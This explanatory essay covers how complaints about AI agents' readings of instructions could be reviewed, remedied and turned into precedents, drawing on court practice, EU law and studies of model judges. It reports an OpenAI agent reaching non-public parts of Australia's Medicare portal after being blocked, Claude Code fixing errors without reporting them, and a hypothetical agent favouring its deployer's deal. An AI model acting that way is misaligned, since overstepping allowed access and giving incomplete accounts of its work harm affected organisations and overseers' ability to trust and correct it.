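The last row leaves out the appeals court for Washington, D.C., which reversed 153 of 176 criminal cases, or 86.9%. No other circuit reversed more than 16.8%. U.S. Courts does not explain why, but President Trump's pardons in January 2025 for people convicted over the attack on the Capitol probably account for many of the reversals. An appeals court that throws out a conviction because of a pardon has not found that the trial judge made a mistake.

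U.S. Courts also counts a judgment as affirmed when an appeals court affirms it in part and reverses it in part, so the figures miss these partial reversals. An appeals court that defers to a trial judge may uphold a decision it would not have made. And people choose whether to appeal, so the figures leave out decisions that nobody challenged.

The Supreme Court's reversal rate shows how much case selection matters. In its October 2024 term, the Court reversed 47 (74.6%) of the 63 lower-court decisions that it either affirmed or reversed, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)*. The Court chooses its cases, often because lower courts disagree or a decision looks doubtful, so this rate does not mean that three-quarters of appeals court rulings are wrong.

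A reviewing court can also be mistaken. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the Supreme Court itself in 1953, "we are infallible only because we are final." The Eleventh Circuit affirmed Yates's conviction, which would have counted in the judge's favour if the Supreme Court had not taken the case and reversed. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court takes so few cases that the appeals courts are often the final arbiters of the law in their regions.

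A company that publishes figures on complaints about its agent will face the same problem. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 readings and gets 500 wrong. Principals notice 100 of the wrong readings and complain about 50 of them, and they also complain about 50 readings that were right. A perfect reviewer would reverse the agent's reading in half of these cases, although the agent's error rate is 5%. If the agent then starts reporting its assumptions clearly, principals might complain about 200 wrong readings instead of 50. With the same 50 mistaken complaints, the reversal rate would rise to 80%, though the agent's error rate is still 5%.

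To estimate the error rate, the company should review a random sample of readings, including ones nobody complained about. If reviewers find five mistakes in a sample of 100, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 11%.

### Choosing a reviewer

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Knows the purpose of the instruction and can order another run | Has a stake in complaints from other people |
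| Deploying organisation | Sees many users' complaints and can change the standing instructions | May benefit from the disputed reading |
| Developer | Can inspect raw traces and rerun the exact model | Knows little about the principal's purpose, and may have to admit a fault in its product |
| Second model | Cheap enough to review every complaint | May make the same mistake |
| Outside body | Has no stake in the result | Works slowly and depends on others for the record |

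When the principal is the one complaining, they are the natural reviewer. They can settle the complaint by saying what they want, without proving that the agent was at fault. This arrangement fails when someone else complains. For example, a principal who likes a perfect efficiency score has a reason to reject a colleague's objection to it.

The organisation that deploys the agent has a different conflict. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds one offer at $450 and another at $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The company could defend this as a permissible reading of "less than $500", and the user might never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for their principal's benefit.

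A person with a complaint about an AI system may need to take it to someone other than the company that deployed the system. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it told him he could claim the discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt was not the chatbot's principal, because it gave him information and did not act for him, but he still needed an independent tribunal to uphold a complaint that the company had rejected.

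Few disputes justify a tribunal. A sensible arrangement would let the principal decide complaints about their own instructions immediately. Complaints by anyone else would go to a person with no stake in the result, and an outside body would hear only cases of serious harm or cases where the deploying organisation or developer might have gained. The developer would still have to supply the record, since it may hold the only raw trace.

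### A second model with the same blind spot

A second model could review each complaint within seconds, and it has no reputation to protect. Its value depends on how often it makes mistakes in the same cases as the first model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options to a question, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

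These were mostly multiple-choice questions, and developers have since replaced many of the models. Newer evidence about instructions supports the same conclusion. No model tested in *AgentAbstain* pointed out the ambiguity in tasks with vague verbs, so using any two of them as agent and reviewer would have given a developer little protection on those tasks.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent misreads one instruction in ten and a second model reviews its work. If the second model's errors are independent of the agent's and it misses one misreading in ten, 1% of instructions end with an undetected misreading. If it misses half of the misreadings because it finds the same things obvious as the agent does, the figure is 5%.

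Having another company's model review the complaint may help, but it is not enough. The developer can also withhold the agent's explanation from the reviewing model, tell that model to argue for the complainant's reading, and send any disagreement between the two models to a person. When both models agree that a complaint is unfounded, the complainant should still be able to reach a human reviewer, because agreement between similar models adds little evidence.

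### A principal who remembers a different instruction

The principal's account of what they meant can also change. For example, an agent told to "clear" a mailbox might archive the messages. The principal says nothing until an auditor finds them a year later, then insists that "clear" meant "delete". The principal may be lying to shift the blame, or may sincerely remember it that way.

People who know how something turned out can misremember what they expected beforehand. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, students estimated the chances of various results. When Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth later asked them to recall those estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. People recalling an instruction after seeing what went wrong may make a similar mistake, though the experiment did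 not test this.

A principal who only wants another run may change their mind freely, and the agent need not establish whether they wanted the same thing before. The original instruction matters when the principal blames the agent, claims compensation or tries to escape a deal that the agent made with somebody else. The reviewer should then ask what the words and context conveyed at the time. Contract law generally takes this approach, judging an agreement by what a reasonable person would have understood from it rather than by a party's private intention.

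The *Chenery* rule keeps an agency from defending its decision with reasons it thought of later, and similar caution should apply to a principal's later explanation of an instruction. An email from before the run that mentions deleting old messages is good evidence of what the principal meant. A statement made after the complaint is much weaker evidence, unless it is used only to decide what to do next. The agent can help by reporting its reading when it acts, since a principal who read "I archived the messages and deleted nothing" and did not object will find it hard to argue later that the instruction plainly called for deletion.

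### Rights in European law

Several European laws give people a right to have a decision explained or to challenge it. Legislators wrote these laws for institutions that make decisions about people, so they are of limited use against an agent that misunderstood its own user.

| Right | Present status | User whose own agent misread them | Third party whom the reading harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intervention and a chance to contest, under GDPR Article 22(3) | Has applied since 2018 | Usually no | Yes, for a significant decision about them that software made alone |
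| Explanation, under AI Act Article 86 | Uncertain until the postponed high-risk rules take effect | Usually no | Yes, for decisions in certain fields |
| Reasons and an appeal, under Digital Services Act Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Has applied in full since February 2024 | No | Only for decisions about online content and accounts |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Suppose an employer tells an agent to reject "unqualified" applicants, and it rejects everyone without a degree. A rejected applicant with twenty years' experience could use this right, but the employer could not use it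 to complain about the agent, because the agent made no decision about the employer.

In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that the EU's Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a decision works and said its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. The Court required a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, in terms the customer could understand. It also suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. Such counterfactual explanations often give poor support for a challenge, so this suggestion fits awkwardly with the purpose the Court gave.

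Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further in one respect because it also covers systems that assist a human decision-maker, as Metikoš and van Domselaar note. It applies to listed high-risk uses, including many in hiring, credit, education and the courts. It entitles the affected person to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a new decision. Legislators added Article 86 late. The Act's only other procedural right is the right to lodge a complaint, under Article 85.

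Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it may be of little use before those dates.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to providing a complete appeal. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to give the user specific reasons and to say whether it used automated means. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision does not bind the platform. Small companies are exempt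 from the duties in Articles 20 and 21.

According to the European Commission, outside bodies overturned the platform's decisions in about half of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. As with appeals in court, this figure covers only the disputes people pursued, so it cannot show how many of the platforms' decisions were wrong.

If a platform's moderation agent misread the platform's policy and removed someone's post, these rules would protect that person. They would not help a user whose own agent posted the wrong photograph. Somebody in the photograph could report it as illegal content and complain if the platform refused to remove it, but that complaint would be about the photograph, not how the agent read its instructions. The user would have to rely on their contract with the provider, consumer law or an ordinary lawsuit.

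### The Medicare portal

None of these arrangements helps people who do not know that an agent has affected them. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, learned of it in September.

OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics. It struggled to find the figures, discovered a way into the portal, and examined technical information and source code while still looking for them.

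OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the access as unauthorised. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal had blocked the agent and the agent had found a way around the blocks. On the published account, this was not a dispute over how to read an instruction, but the case is relevant here because of what happened to the notice.

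Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time, which is why some reports put the breach on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
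| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national security officials learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it publicly |

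The email came 83 days after the access. OpenAI had apparently not identified the incident for up to 54 of those days, and found it during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then knew about the incident for at least 29 days without telling the agency.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing those affected. He said it should have informed them much sooner, even with partial information, and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

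Until 10 September, Services Australia could not have asked for the logs, disputed OpenAI's account or demanded a remedy, because it did not know there was anything to dispute. Meanwhile, it left open a weakness that someone else could have used. If the deadline for an appeal had been thirty days after the agent's action, the right to appeal would have expired in July.

OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in a later statement it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Early notices will often contain mistakes, so the sender needs to follow up with corrections. Otherwise, the person affected may decide not to complain because of a mistaken reassurance.

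OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. Kwon said the company would now notify those affected immediately and send regular updates (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. A legal duty would be firmer than a company's promise, but a company cannot report an incident it has not discovered. To discover incidents, it needs to keep records of what its agents do and search them.

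The same duty should apply, on a smaller scale, to ordinary misreadings. If a principal discovers that an agent sent a supplier the wrong order or gave a colleague an inflated result, the principal should tell the supplier or colleague without waiting for a complaint.

### Undoing, compensation and correction

A successful complaint can lead to three kinds of remedy, and many cases need more than one.

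The principal can undo the agent's action by restoring a deleted folder, canceling an order or running the simulation again from 7. This is the best remedy when available, but it can harm people who relied on the first reading. A seller who has already shipped the goods can fairly object to a cancellation, especially if nothing suggested that the agent had exceeded its instructions. Agency law may then hold the principal to the deal.

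Compensation covers losses that nobody can undo. A human agent who overspends may have to pay the difference, but when an AI agent overspends, the user bears the loss unless the deploying organisation or the developer pays. Their contracts often limit what they owe. A company that wants people to trust its agent with purchases could promise to refund spending above a stated limit, so that users wouldn't have to prove who was at fault.

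A correction changes the information or instructions that remain after the agent has acted. For the gravitational-wave test, Inguglia would replace the manuscript that reports a perfect score and tell anyone who had used that score. He could also state in the specification that the range must start at 7. Whether that correction should govern later tasks is a separate question about precedent.

OpenAI's response in Australia was mostly corrective. The company apologised, restricted its research systems to cached copies of web pages and expanded its monitoring. It says the new monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. These measures make a repetition less likely but do not undo the access, since once a person or company has seen information, nobody can make it private from them again.

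Lost time is equally hard to return. Yates could not recover his thirty days in prison. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected may win her complaint after someone else has started the job. The employer can pay her or consider her for the next vacancy, but neither gives her the job she lost. Corrections also tend to reach fewer people than the mistake did. Inguglia could write to every colleague who he knew had used the perfect score and still miss the people who had heard it from them.

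## Publishing decided readings and applying them to later cases

A correction usually fixes one result for one person. If Inguglia had told Claude Code to start the range at 7, his next run would have been right, but another physicist who later typed the same phrase could still have got 8. Courts avoid some of this repetition by publishing opinions and treating them as precedents.

### How strangers use a published opinion

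People who had no part in a case can criticise the opinion, use it to predict later rulings and rely on it when they decide what to do. The *Harvard Law Review* criticised the *Yates* plurality for not stating its constitutional concern. A fishing captain can learn from the same opinion that throwing undersized grouper overboard is not a crime under section 1519, though other laws still forbid it.

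*Yates* later helped Joseph Fischer, whom prosecutors charged over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol under another obstruction provision from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court cited *Yates* and limited that provision to interference with records, documents, objects and other things used in an official proceeding. Fischer's lawyers could find the earlier opinion, and its reasons were broad enough to apply to cases that didn't involve fish.

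### Why a correction stays in one conversation

A language model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, normally stay fixed while people use the model. When a principal corrects an agent, the correction becomes part of the text the model reads for the rest of that conversation, but the next user's conversation starts without it. Some products save notes between conversations, but usually only for the same user or organisation. A developer may later train a new model on old conversations, but one correction among millions may have no effect, and nobody can look up which reading the model learned.

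Suppose 1,000 people give an agent the same ambiguous instruction. The agent misreads it in 300 cases, and 60 of those people correct the agent. The next person still faces a 30% chance of a misreading.

A correction can carry over to later runs if someone writes it into a file. Once Codex had fixed the errors it met in the first gravitational-wave run, its run time fell from about sixteen minutes to six. Inguglia points out that he could also use Codex's reports to correct the specification for future runs. Claude Code fixed errors without reporting them, which left the specification wrong, so the next agent to use it would meet the same errors.

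### Five models reading the same rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that a similar gap exists in how developers train models. It examines Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes principles in ordinary language and a model applies them. The model criticises and revises responses using a randomly chosen principle, then judges which of two responses fits a principle better. Those judgments help train the final model.

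Each judgment depends on how the model reads the principle. In law, appeals courts publicly review how lower courts interpret rules. He et al. say alignment methods have no comparable protection, so a doubtful reading can pass straight into training.

To measure how much readings vary, the researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules for judging individual responses. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether ChatGPT's responses in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, followed these rules. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, and the five rules they disagreed on most to 5,000.

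The study measures disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of models that answer "yes" and q the share that answer "no", then

entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

A share of zero adds nothing. For a 4–1 vote, the formula gives −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), which is 0.26 + 0.46, or 0.72 bits.

| Vote | Shares | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.72 |
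| 3–2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.97 |

A single dissent therefore gives a conversation about three-quarters of the highest score five models can reach. A rule's overall score is the average of its scores across conversations. If the models agree on 50 of 100 conversations, split 4–1 on 30 and 3–2 on 20, the average is 0.41.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Each model may have dissented much less often than that, since a panel of five would split in half of all cases if each model independently departed from a shared reading only 13% of the time. But two rules split the panel in more than 85% of conversations, compared with the 94% expected if each model had decided by coin toss. One of these rules requires a response to recognise a right to equality and protection against discrimination, and the other requires it to "indicate a desire solely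 for humanity's benefit".

Much of the disagreement may be about whether a rule applies at all. An answer to a programming question is unlikely to mention equality, and it is unclear from the rule whether such an answer complies. He et al. note that Constitutional AI has no explicit check for whether a rule applies. They also had one model apply the rules under twelve methods of interpretation. Its judgments on the equality rule hardly changed from one method to another, even though the panel was deeply divided on that rule.

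### Interpretive instructions and revised rules

The study tested two remedies. The first was to tell all five models to read a rule in the same way. Of the twelve instructions used for this, one was to read the rule narrowly, based on its text, another was to read it broadly, based on its purpose, and the other ten were adapted from legal canons.

The models disagreed most, or nearly most, on the five rules tested when they had no instruction on how to interpret them. But the best instruction depended on the rule. Most of the twelve instructions reduced disagreement about a rule on minimising assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one reduced disagreement overall, once the study counted the new disagreements each instruction caused. Leaving the method of interpretation open isn't neutral, because all five models leaned towards broad readings on average.

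The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model judged responses under each of the twelve instructions, acting as twelve simulated interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wording. The table shows the best revisions among those that a majority of seven human annotators thought had kept the original meaning.

| Original rule, in short | Main change | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
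| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

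For scale, a vote of 11–1 in every conversation would give an average of 0.414.

The first revision shows how agreement can come from changing a rule. A cake recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so its compliance is clear only under the new version. The change may be sensible, but it is closer to a legislature's work than to a court's.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a 5–0 vote has zero entropy even if all five models are wrong, and different models often make the same mistakes. One of the study's methods selected revisions for low disagreement and turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the annotators did not accept that method's revisions as faithful to the originals. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency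 does not guarantee what the rule's author intended, and that people sometimes leave rules ambiguous on purpose.

Neither remedy creates an appeal or a precedent. Nobody can complain about a particular judgment, and deciding one case does not affect the next.

### Newer models and long lists of rules

The five models are now several generations old. Some of the same researchers have since tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026). That study tested whether each model gives consistent answers, so its results do not show whether newer models agree more with one another.

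In one experiment, six models judged 500 scenarios against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Each model applied every rule on its own and again as part of the full list. In one scenario, an assistant tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the full list.

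Depending on the model, judgments changed significantly for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, almost always towards leniency. The verdict on the whole list also conflicted with the separate verdicts more often as the list grew, from roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Part of that growth occurs because one separate finding of a violation is enough to create a conflict, and a longer list gives more chances for one. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of rules at random, it would raise at least one false alarm in 2% of scenarios with two rules and 44% with 57.

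Making the models go through the rules one by one helped three and made two worse. Training one model to match its separate verdicts cut its conflict rate from 71% to 37.5%. Rewriting the list of rules also helped, and both rewritten lists set out which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

If agents treat past rulings as they treat these rules, an agent may follow a ruling when it is the only one provided, but excuse departing from it when it is one in a list of fifty.

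### Repositories of decided cases

A developer could collect decided cases for a model to follow. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes four steps:

1. Gather real questions that people might ask an AI system in one field.
2. Ask experts which features of those questions matter.
3. Have a language model vary those features to create new cases.
4. Ask members of the public to judge the cases and improve them.

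In the dispute about the 7, the features might include the detection threshold and the purpose of the test. A variation could lower the threshold to 5, or say that the test should only confirm that the search finds strong signals. People's judgments of these variations would show which facts change the answer, which a single ruling often leaves unclear.

A model using a repository has to find similar cases and then decide which of them apply, as *Case Law Grounding* (2023) sets out. The second step is harder because wording is an unreliable guide to which cases apply. Another instruction with a range of [7, 50] might concern page numbers, while one about the lowest dose in a drug trial might raise the same question about limits in different words.

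*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the main argument for using cases, which is that people can agree about particular cases when they cannot agree on a general principle. Five justices agreed on the outcome in *Yates* without agreeing on a principle, which left the ruling's reach uncertain. The essay's author has since begun working with the repository researchers, so the essay is not an independent assessment of their approach.

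Kolt and colleagues doubt that current AI systems can make the complex moral judgments that good analogies require. A repository also lacks a court's authority. It binds an agent only if a developer or principal tells the agent to follow it, and somebody has to check that the agent does.

### Published behaviour documents

Developers can also publish the rules they want their models to follow and revise those rules when a dispute exposes a gap. According to Liao and colleagues, only OpenAI and Anthropic have public, up-to-date official documents of this kind.

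One of the highest-ranked rules in the Model Spec is that models should respect "the letter and spirit" of instructions. For "SNR in [7, 50]", the letter favours 7, but the spirit depends on what the test was for. Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which Anthropic expects to revise, Claude should resolve the constitution's own unclear passages in the way that makes the whole document most coherent. A document written for millions of users is unlikely to settle what one physicist meant by a range.

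Publishing the rules lets outsiders test them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used three models as evaluators to judge whether responses complied with the Model Spec, and the evaluators sometimes reached opposite conclusions. In one case, a user wanted a home-school curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response listed many other science topics in detail. OpenAI's o3 found no scientific falsehood in the response, but the evaluators disagreed about whether deliberately leaving out the two topics broke the rule on factual accuracy.

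OpenAI could settle that question by adding the case to the document with a ruling and a reason. If it only changed the rule's wording, readers would see what is different, but not which dispute prompted the change or how to treat a similar one. Kolt and colleagues also complain that developers often choose their principles without much public input or scrutiny. Users can criticise a published rule but have no right to a ruling on their criticism.

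### An organisation's log of settled readings

An organisation can keep its own log without waiting for a developer. The closest tested example comes from content moderation. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco, which sells AI security products, defines categories such as harassment.

Cisco's definition of harassment was spread across a short public description, a workbook of reviewers' rulings and a prompt inside its software. These sometimes contradicted one another, for instance on whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment. The company merged them into one document of more than 300 lines and keeps improving its definitions in this way:

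1. Models from different companies classify the same conversations using the document.
2. When they disagree, an AI system finds the unclear passage and drafts a change.
3. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change.
4. The models repeat the test, to check that the change settled the disagreement without causing new ones.

The largest improvement was in judging whether a user intended harassment. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when given a paragraph-long definition and in 0.4 when given the full document, a 57-fold fall. Both rates are low because most conversations are harmless. Other improvements were much smaller. For example, disagreement between Opus and Gemini 3.1 on hateful content fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

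Three leading models still disagreed with each other 191 times when given the full documents. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements and found that most reflected real ambiguities, where each model relied on a different provision of the same document. Adding rulings can therefore create new conflicts between them, as it does in case law.

A log for agents could begin with complaints that a reviewer has already decided. Before acting on an unclear phrase, the agent would search for a relevant entry, then tell the principal which entry it followed or why the new case was different. The results with long lists of rules suggest giving the agent only the few relevant entries and stating which prevails if they conflict. The organisation should run the same task with and without an entry to see whether it changes what the agent does.

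### Repeating one error everywhere

If a settled reading is wrong, applying it consistently repeats the error in every later case. Suppose an agent reads an ambiguous phrase afresh in each of 1,000 tasks and gets it right 70% of the time, so that on average 300 tasks go wrong. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time settles the reading first, the expected number of mistakes falls to 100, but there is a 90% chance of no mistakes and a 10% chance of 1,000.

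A settled error is also harder to notice. Different results from repeated runs can reveal an ambiguity, but a log removes that warning by making every run give the same answer. In the American system, disagreement can still reveal ambiguity, because appeals courts in different regions can read the same statute differently until the Supreme Court settles the question. An organisation could copy this by waiting for several disputes before settling a question, and by sometimes running a task without the log to compare the results.

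People also need a way to challenge the log entry itself. If a colleague complains about the agent's reading, replying only that the agent followed the log shows that it was consistent but doesn't answer the complaint. The reviewer should be able to overrule the entry, find the earlier tasks that used it and tell the people who relied on that work, so each task's record has to name the entries the agent applied.

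### Publication and privacy

Courts usually accept that publishing an opinion exposes the people in it. Anyone can read that Yates had undersized fish thrown overboard, although courts sometimes replace names with initials or seal part of a record. A principal who gives an agent an instruction has not chosen to make it public, and the instruction may mention a client's illness or a company's plans.

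Removing names may not be enough to make an entry anonymous. Many people in the field would recognize Inguglia from an entry about 100 simulated signals in noise from the Einstein Telescope. But removing too much makes an entry useless, since nobody could apply the ruling about the 7 without knowing that the detection threshold was 8. The writer should keep the facts that the ruling depends on and make the rest more general.

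Some rulings are also risky to publish because of their subject. Berlin and Swanda withhold their documents because the documents describe harmful behaviour in detail and include examples that people could misuse. The concern is reasonable, but withholding the documents means outsiders cannot criticise the rulings or predict how Cisco's system will treat a new case.

An organisation could share the question, ruling and reason widely, but let only reviewers see the original conversation. Before an entry leaves the organisation, the principal should see the text and have a chance to object.

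### An entry for "SNR in [7, 50]"

The ruling in this example is invented. Inguglia never ruled on the dispute, but he does call the literal reading more faithful to the instruction and its result more informative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should an agent keep the lower end of a requested range when it is below the detection threshold? |
| Words and context | "SNR in [7, 50]"; the program counts a signal as detected above 8 |
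| Purpose | To test the search near its threshold |
| What happened | One agent used 8 to 48 and found 100 of 100 signals. Another used 7 to 50 and found 99. Neither mentioned the ambiguity. |
| Ruling | Start at 7, and report that some signals may be too weak to detect |
| Reason | A test near the threshold needs signals on both sides of it |
| Best opposing argument | Missing a signal below the threshold is not a fault in the search |
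| Not decided | Tests that only confirm that the search finds detectable signals |
| Authority | The principal decided; the ruling applies to this team's tests |
| Review | After one year, or sooner if someone challenges the ruling |

If a colleague asked for a range of [6, 50] in another test near the threshold, the agent could follow the entry and start at 6. But if the colleague only wanted to confirm that the search worked, the entry would not settle the question, and the agent should state its assumption or ask.

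The entry leaves out the telescope, the agents' names and the principal's identity, but someone who knew the experiment could still recognise the numbers. In a confidential dispute, the writer could replace the numbers with "a lower limit just below the threshold", which keeps the relationship the ruling depends on.
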